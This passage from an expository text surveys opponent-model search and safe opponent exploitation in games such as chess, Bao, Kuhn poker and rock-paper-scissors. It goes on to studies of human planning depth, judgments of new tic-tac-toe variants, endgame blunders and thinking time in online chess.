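A player who knows her opponent this well can build the knowledge into her search. Two groups developed the same method independently in 1993: David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch in Israel, and Hiroyuki Iida, Jos Uiterwijk and Jaap van den Herik in the Netherlands. In *opponent-model search*, the agent still picks the best move for itself, but at the opponent's turn it follows the move that it thinks the opponent will choose:

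v(p) = the largest v(q), when the agent moves

v(p) = v(q*), when the opponent moves

Here q ranges over the positions one move away, and q* is the one the opponent would choose according to his own evaluation function. At the end of each line of play, the agent uses its own estimate.

Minimax rejected the knight sacrifice for a quiet move worth 0, because the sacrifice was worth +1 if Black accepted but −0.5 if he declined. If White knows that Black will accept, opponent-model search values the sacrifice at +1 and plays it. Iida and colleagues compared the *possible gain*, here 1 − 0 = 1, with the *risk* if Black judges positions as White does, here 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. If White is unsure, she should sacrifice when she thinks the probability p that Black will accept is above 1/3, since p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) is then positive. Donkers extended opponent-model search to handle such uncertainty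 by treating the opponent as a mixture of known types.

*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) allows the opponent to have a model of the agent too. The agent's model then consists of the opponent's evaluation function and what the opponent believes about the agent, which may include what the opponent thinks the agent believes about him. Carmel and Markovitch also tried to learn such models. In *The M\* Algorithm* (1994), they point out that people adjust their play to their opponent, whereas a minimax program plays the same way against a novice and an expert.

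The method can fail even when the agent knows the opponent's evaluation function perfectly. Suppose White can play a safe move worth +0.5 or a sharp move that gives Black two replies. White correctly estimates one reply at 0. She estimates the other at +3, but Black knows it is really worth −1.

Using minimax, White assumes that Black will avoid the reply White rates at +3, so White values the sharp move at 0 and plays the safe one. Using opponent-model search, White correctly predicts that Black will choose that reply, but mistakes it for a blunder and plays the sharp move, expecting +3 and getting −1. Whenever the agent's estimates differ from the opponent's, the agent can mistake its own error for the opponent's, and acting on an accurate prediction then leads it into the position it has misjudged.

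Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004), in *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, tested how much this matters in Bao, an East African board game in which players move stones around rows of holes. They wrote or trained five evaluation functions and had each play 400 games against the other four. The opponent always used minimax to a depth of six single moves. Whenever the agent used a model of the opponent, it knew the opponent's evaluation function exactly.

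| Agent's method | Wins with a simple count of stones (of 400) | Wins with the best function (of 400) | Wins with all five (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimax, depth 6 | 127 | 287 | 986 |
| opponent model, depth 6 | 161 | 256 | 999 |
| opponent model, depth 6, better predictions | 174 | 299 | 1,057 |
| opponent model only between moves of equal minimax value, depth 6 | 180 | 291 | 1,074 |
| minimax, depth 8 | 191 | 314 | 1,265 |
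| opponent model, depth 8, better predictions | 257 | 321 | 1,367 |

The basic opponent model made almost no difference overall, and the best evaluation function won 31 fewer games with it. The predictions were poor partly because the agent started its search one move earlier than the opponent, so it searched the opponent's replies less deeply than the opponent did. Searching those replies one move deeper gave the better predictions in the table.

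Using the model only to choose between moves of equal minimax value added 88 wins in total. Chance would not easily explain that total, although for four of the five functions the gain was within the margin of error. This is the choice between A and B again, except that the agent relied on estimates, so it couldn't be sure the moves were really equal. Searching two moves deeper without any model added 279 wins. Combining deeper search with better predictions gave the best result.

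An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1970, James Slagle and John Dixon had a Kalah program add a bonus to the value of positions with several good moves. It beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones per game, while searching one move deeper gained 1.61 stones. Both programs looked only two single moves ahead, so the figures may not apply to modern programs.

An agent with extra computing time should therefore usually spend it on deeper search before trying to predict a particular opponent. The search method also affects how accurate the prediction must be. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, found that in a simple real-time strategy game, Monte Carlo tree search was much less sensitive to errors in the opponent model than a method that evolves whole plans.

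### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In games with hidden information, the safe choice is an equilibrium strategy. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this too cautious against weak opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors game where scissors doubles the stakes, the equilibrium mixture wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays scissors. Playing rock every time exploits that opponent, but another player could exploit it by playing paper.

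One compromise, *restricted Nash response*, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. If the model is "always scissors", the first player's best strategy depends on w as follows:

| Trust in the model, w | Best strategy | Result if the model is right | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | equilibrium mixture | 0 | 0 |
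| 0.2 to 0.6 | rock 0.8, scissors 0.2 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| above 0.6 | always rock | +2 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns 80 percent of the maximum gain while risking only 40 percent of the maximum loss. But the player still has to decide how far to trust her model, and she can end up with less than the game's value.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, define *safe exploitation* as trying to profit from an opponent's weaknesses while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found that a player can do this over repeated games if she risks no more than the opponent has already given her through mistakes, which they call *gifts*.

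Suppose the second player in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, "pass", which always loses him a point. If he passes once while the first player uses her equilibrium mixture, he gives her a point that no sensible opponent would give. She can then play rock in the next round, because she can lose at most that point, which leaves her with at least 0 over the two rounds.

Playing scissors every time is not a gift in this sense, because it earns the opponent exactly 0 against the equilibrium mixture, just as good play does. If he never passes, she has nothing to risk, so a strictly safe player cannot exploit his habit, however obvious it is.

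A player also needs to distinguish gifts from luck. Suppose she plays the equilibrium mixture in the first round and then plays rock whenever she has won. An opponent can play rock first and paper second. With probability 0.4 she plays paper and wins the first round, but she then loses a point in the second. Her first round averages 0, so her total averages −0.4, even though she risked only points she had won.

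*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) explains how the poker program Libratus used gifts, which are amounts the opponent loses by mistake. A program that re-solves the rest of a hand normally can't let the opponent earn more than under its old plan. But if he has already lost at least a certain amount by mistake earlier in the hand, the new plan can give that amount back. The program can then choose from more plans without becoming more exploitable.

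Measuring a gift exactly requires an equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest games. Jeary and Turrini note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, usually ones with known equilibria, but doesn't scale to games like no-limit Texas hold'em. Ge, Xu and colleagues argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) that the usual safety standard is too strict, because any strategy a program can compute for such a game is probably exploitable to some extent. They propose *adaptation safety*, which requires only that adapting to an opponent doesn't make the program more exploitable.

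This standard is more practical for a bounded agent, but it protects the agent only as well as its original strategy did. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the effectiveness of existing opponent models in games with hidden information "quite limited".

### An opponent who looks only a few moves ahead

An agent might know how its opponent thinks instead of having to learn his habits. Kroer and Sandholm study a fully rational player who faces a player with limited lookahead. The limited player looks k levels down the game tree, gives each position there a value and picks the move with the highest expected value. He accounts for the rational player's strategy within those k levels, and he may change his plan later when he sees further.

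The rational player commits to a strategy first, knowing how the limited player will respond. Kroer and Sandholm show that she can find her best strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree if three conditions hold:

- The limited player can see the whole position.
- He looks only one move ahead.
- When moves look equally good to him, he chooses by a fixed rule or in the way that is worst for her.

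Under these conditions, his favourite moves don't depend on her strategy. She can list them in advance, delete all his other moves and solve the smaller game that remains. If he looks two moves ahead, his choice depends on what she plans to do next, so changing her plan may change his moves. The problem is then NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. It is also NP-hard if part of the position is hidden from him.

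The problem is also hard if he breaks ties in her favour, whereas if he breaks them against her, she faces an ordinary zero-sum game. When he helps her, she has to find the best combination of her moves and his, and she may have to make the same move in positions she can't tell apart. Kroer and Sandholm prove that no fast method can always guarantee her more than 7/8 of the best result unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

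They tested the model on two tiny poker games and assumed that ties always went against the rational player. The limited player's estimates were the values of positions in an equilibrium, plus varying amounts of random error. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, a rational player who moved first could profit from a limited player who looked one level ahead, even when the estimates contained no error. Those estimates were based on the rational player continuing to play the equilibrium, and she could profit by playing differently. A limited player who looked two levels ahead got the full value of the game. The rational player's gains rose steadily as the estimates became less accurate.

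In the larger game, which has four cards and two rounds of betting, looking two levels ahead protected the limited player much better than looking one level ahead when his estimates were good. When Kroer and Sandholm added large errors to all the estimates, including those for finished games, the extra lookahead made little difference. The method solved this game, whose tree has 199 positions, in seconds, but did not solve one with 1,935 positions within two hours.

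The rational player has to know the limited player's evaluation function, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that if she gets it wrong, she may be exploited herself. An opponent could even cause the error on purpose by playing scissors until she switches to rock and then playing paper. Kroer and Sandholm therefore recommend the model mainly for opponents who wouldn't set such traps, like passengers deciding whether to buy a ticket or a population of cells adapting to a treatment. In 2018, they and Gabriele Farina published a version that allows for uncertainty about the evaluation function and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result.

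## How do people choose in games they cannot solve?

To exploit an opponent who sees only a few moves ahead, a player needs to know how far the opponent looks and how he judges the positions he foresees. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied these questions in 1946 by having chess players think aloud as they chose their moves. Researchers now also infer how people think from their moves and how long they take to choose them, sometimes across millions of games.

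### Inferring depth from moves

A beginner and an expert may choose the same move for different reasons, so a move doesn't show how far ahead the player looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore built a program that makes human-like choices, adjusted it to match each person, and measured how far ahead the adjusted program looked (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023).

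Their game is a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, enough to reward looking ahead. The program chooses a move as follows:

1. It estimates a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and giving each a weight, much as Shannon's formula does in chess. It then adds some random error.
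2. On each move it ignores some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
3. It repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and drops moves that look poor.
4. It stops at a random point and plays the move with the highest value.

For each person, the researchers looked for the weights, error size, lapse rate, threshold for dropping moves and amount of search that best predicted her choices. Her *planning depth* is the length of the best line in the program's search tree when it uses these settings.

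In the first experiment, forty people played each other without a time limit. The program predicted 40.8 percent of the moves that were not used to fit it. When the program searched more, people tended to take longer (an average correlation of 0.35). The squares it considered also resembled those that ten people looked at in an eye-tracking experiment (0.54). Thirty observers tried to tell its play from human play and were right 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

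To study practice, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions. Between the first session and the last, planning depth rose by about one move, the share of overlooked patterns fell by about five percentage points, and the players gained 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to greater depth and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, while slightly worse pattern weights lowered the rating by about 7. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so they didn't plan further ahead simply by taking more time.

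The researchers then analysed games by 1,000 users of a phone app. Over 100 games, depth rose by almost as much as in the laboratory. These players also learned better weights, perhaps because they started with worse ones than the laboratory group.

The evidence that people look further ahead as they gain expertise is stronger than the evidence for how far they look. The fitted programs looked four to six single moves ahead, further than participants said they looked or earlier studies had found. One reason is that the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They could not tell from the moves alone how readily people stop searching, but the estimated depth rose with expertise under a range of assumptions about stopping.

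Chess researchers have long debated whether experts win by looking further ahead or by recognising patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a comment on the study, takes up this debate. The two explanations may be hard to separate. In a memory experiment, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to estimate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets experts judge more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. They also expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, where many useful patterns are not obvious to a beginner.

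People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes gem-collecting puzzles that required people to plan one to eight steps ahead. The researchers compared each person's first plan, before any backtracking, with the plans of programs that looked different distances ahead. At every required depth, the program that looked exactly that far ahead matched people's plans best. But the puzzles have no opponent, so this finding may not apply to games where people must also consider many possible replies.

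### A first look at an unfamiliar game

Most studies of game playing look at people who have played a game many times. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested more than 1,000 people on 121 two-player variations on tic-tac-toe, almost all new to them. In one, three in a row wins on a 5 by 5 board. In others, a completed row loses, only diagonal rows count, or the second player places two pieces on the first turn.

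In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and saw an empty board. They estimated the chance of a draw and, if there was no draw, the chance that the first player would win. If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, someone who answers 20 percent and 75 percent gives the first player an expected result of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = +0.4. A fair game has an expected result of 0.

Collins and colleagues propose that people make these judgments by imagining a few quick games between players who look only one move ahead. In an earlier version of the study, *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave a formula for how an imagined player values a move:

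value = 2^(1 − d) + 2^a + 2^b

Here d is the distance from the centre of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is the length of the longest row the move makes for the player. The number b is the length of the longest row the move denies the opponent, minus 0.5 because people tend to favour attack over defence. The formula counts only rows that could still grow long enough to win. If the move wins at once, a goes up by 1, and if it blocks an immediate win, the formula doesn't subtract the 0.5.

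Suppose four in a row wins and two moves are equally far from the centre, with d = 0.5. The first makes three in a row and denies the opponent only a single piece, so its value is 1.4 + 8 + 1.4 = 10.8. The second denies the opponent three in a row but leaves the player's piece isolated, so its value is 1.4 + 2 + 5.7 = 9.1. The imagined player chooses at random with probabilities proportional to e raised to these values, so if these were the only two moves, the player would choose the first about 85 percent of the time.

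The 2026 study compared people's average judgments of the 121 games with the results of simulated games between different kinds of player. The figures show how much of the variation between games each kind accounted for:

| Simulated players | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| choose moves at random | 47% |
| look one move ahead | 81% |
| look about five moves ahead, with a more refined evaluation | 65% |
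| use Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |

When Collins and colleagues split the participants into two groups, one group's judgments accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the other's, so the one-move model could hardly have done better. The model that looked five moves ahead examined about 500 times as many positions. The researchers could calculate the result of best play for 78 of the games. These results accounted for 62 percent of the variation in people's judgments, and people usually recognised which player had the advantage.

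Another 302 people played 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe against each other, once each. On average, the one-move model assigned about 1.7 times as much probability to the moves they made as the deeper model did, and about twice as much as random choice. It predicted moves best of the three in 37 of the 41 games. It did comparatively poorly in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a row loses. Towards the end of a game, models that looked further ahead did about as well as the one-move model.

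The players could also offer a draw, which let the researchers study when people give up on a game. Players accepted 83 of the 142 offers. Their decisions depended on how good their position was and how long the game was likely to last, and they were somewhat more willing to play on if other people had rated the game fun.

These experiments cover only games about making rows, a type most people know from childhood. The close fit also doesn't prove that people imagine whole games. Zhang and colleagues gave participants an optional practice board, and many used it to play against an imaginary opponent, often poorly. This supports simulation, but how many games people imagine is uncertain. The 2024 model used 20, many of them cut short, while the 2026 study found that about six best reproduced how much people's answers varied.

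### Mistakes in endings with a known result

Tablebases let researchers check people's moves against true values. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games played online and about a million tournament games between leading players. It excludes positions that were already lost, since no move can make their true value worse. This leaves 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. The paper counts a move as a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

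They measured the difficulty of a position by its *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player who moved at random would blunder at exactly this rate. Real players do much better, and a simple formula describes roughly how much. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and the blunder potential is β, then

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

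The best fit was c = 15 for the amateurs and c = 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The difference between the columns probably reflects time as well as skill, because most of the amateur games were extremely fast. In the amateur data, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

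In games with three minutes per side, the blunder rate rose sharply when a player had only a few seconds left, but barely changed with more time above about ten seconds. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with about 50 seconds left did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which of 600,000 amateur decisions were blunders. Half were, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Predictions based on blunder potential alone were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those based on the two players' ratings and 53 percent for those based on the time left. Predictions based on a fuller measure of difficulty were right 75 percent of the time, and adding ratings and time did not improve them.

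Skill still matters. Ratings separate players well over a whole game because small differences add up. Suppose one player blunders on 1 percent of moves and another on 2 percent. We can hardly tell them apart from a single move, but over 40 moves the first has a 33 percent chance of blundering at least once and the second a 55 percent chance. The comparison also depends on the data, in which difficulty varied over almost its whole possible range. When Anderson and colleagues looked at 25 common positions one at a time, to hold difficulty constant, ratings predicted blunders 62 percent of the time.

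The study's two main weaknesses are that it covers only endings with few pieces, mostly played very fast, and that blunder potential ignores how easy the right move is to see. The simpler of Jansen's two methods for choosing between drawn moves ignores this too. Yet even among positions with only one sound move, people blundered more often when there were more alternatives, which gives that method some support.

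In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The blunder turned a forced win into a draw, so it was not a calculated risk. Anderson and colleagues don't explain this. Stronger players may have learned a rule that usually works but fails in these positions, as a program's evaluation function can.

### Thinking longer where it pays

In these endings, players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even in the same position with the same time left. Players who know the ending move at once, while those who don't know it think for longer and still often get it wrong, so the finding doesn't mean that thinking made their moves worse. To judge whether people use their time well, we need to know how much they could gain by thinking.

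Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, estimated this gain for 519 million moves from 12.5 million games played on Lichess in 2019. They had Stockfish choose a move in each position after looking only one single move ahead, to stand for a player who hardly thinks. They then had it search 15 single moves deep, and treated the result as the truth:

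gain from thinking = winning chance after the best move − winning chance after the quick choice

Both chances come from the deep search. In one position, the shallow search takes a pawn with Black's queen. The deep search finds that this lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black should offer to exchange queens instead, so thinking is worth a lot. When both searches choose the same move, the gain is 0.

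Players took longer to move when the gain was larger, at all 11 combinations of starting time and extra time per move. As the gain rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1.1 percent of the starting time in both cases. The connection was modestly stronger for better players, but even for them the correlation between time and gain within a game was weak, roughly between 0.1 and 0.2.

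A player can't know the gain from thinking in advance, because that would require knowing the answer. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected gain, for a player with only a rough idea of what each move is worth. This is the value of computation before subtracting anything for the time it takes. Expected gain predicted thinking times better than the actual gain did. Even when the quick choice was the best move and thinking gained nothing, players took longer if other moves might well have turned out better. However, the researchers set the amount of uncertainty by comparing the shallow and deep searches, so the player in their calculation still has some information that a real player lacks.

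The study measured how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning by comparing win rates in equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Suppose, as an invented example, that players with an even position win 50 percent of games with 90 seconds left and 45 percent with 60 seconds left. Thinking for 30 seconds then lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if finding a better move raises that chance by more than five points. In the real data, the loss grew faster and faster as players used more time, and it was larger when they had less time left. A player who weighed the gain from thinking against this loss would think longer when the gain was larger, but each further increase in the gain would add less time. The players in the data behaved this way.

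People also departed from this ideal by moving slowest in the middle of the game instead of speeding up steadily as their time ran down. They took different amounts of time in games with different clock settings, even when the position, the gain and the time left were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may follow simple habits for each type of game. The engine is an imperfect stand-in for a human, though the main results held when the researchers replaced its quick choices with those of a program trained to imitate weaker players.

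Extra time doesn't always lead to better play. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, choosing the limit at random for each game so that it did not depend on how hard people found the position. With 20 seconds instead of 5, estimated planning depth rose by about 0.6 of a single move, but playing strength did not improve. According to their model, players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. The reason for this is unclear. With only 30 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in strength.

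### Rival explanations for the same behaviour

Estimates of how far inexperienced players look ahead differ between studies. First-time players in the study by Collins and colleagues chose moves as if they looked one move ahead, while van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of about five even in the first session of a similar game. Experience explains part of this difference, since that session included about 20 games. Differences between the models may explain another part. The one-move formula includes points for blocking the opponent's row, so it accounts for a reply without searching for it. If a person recognises a dangerous pattern at a glance and a model doesn't include that pattern, the model can find the same move only by searching deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed that their method can distinguish depth from the weights of patterns in their model, but they acknowledge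 that people may use other patterns. It is therefore safer to compare depths within one study than between studies.

It is also unclear what makes people stop thinking. They might stop when the expected gain no longer justifies the time, as Good's standard requires. They might instead satisfice, examining moves until one seems good enough. A satisficer would also take longer in many of the positions where thinking is worth more, because the first moves she considers there are more likely to fall short. Or people may just be slower when a choice is hard. Russek and colleagues note that in many tasks, response times rise with difficulty at a diminishing rate, which could produce the same curve. They prefer their own explanation because it also accounts for the effects of the clock settings, but they did not identify the process that players follow.

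An experiment could separate these explanations by recording the order in which people consider moves. Suppose a player finds a move that meets her usual standard but thinks several others might be much better. A satisficer would play the move at once, while a player who weighed the likely gain from more thinking against the time it would take would go on thinking if she had plenty of time.
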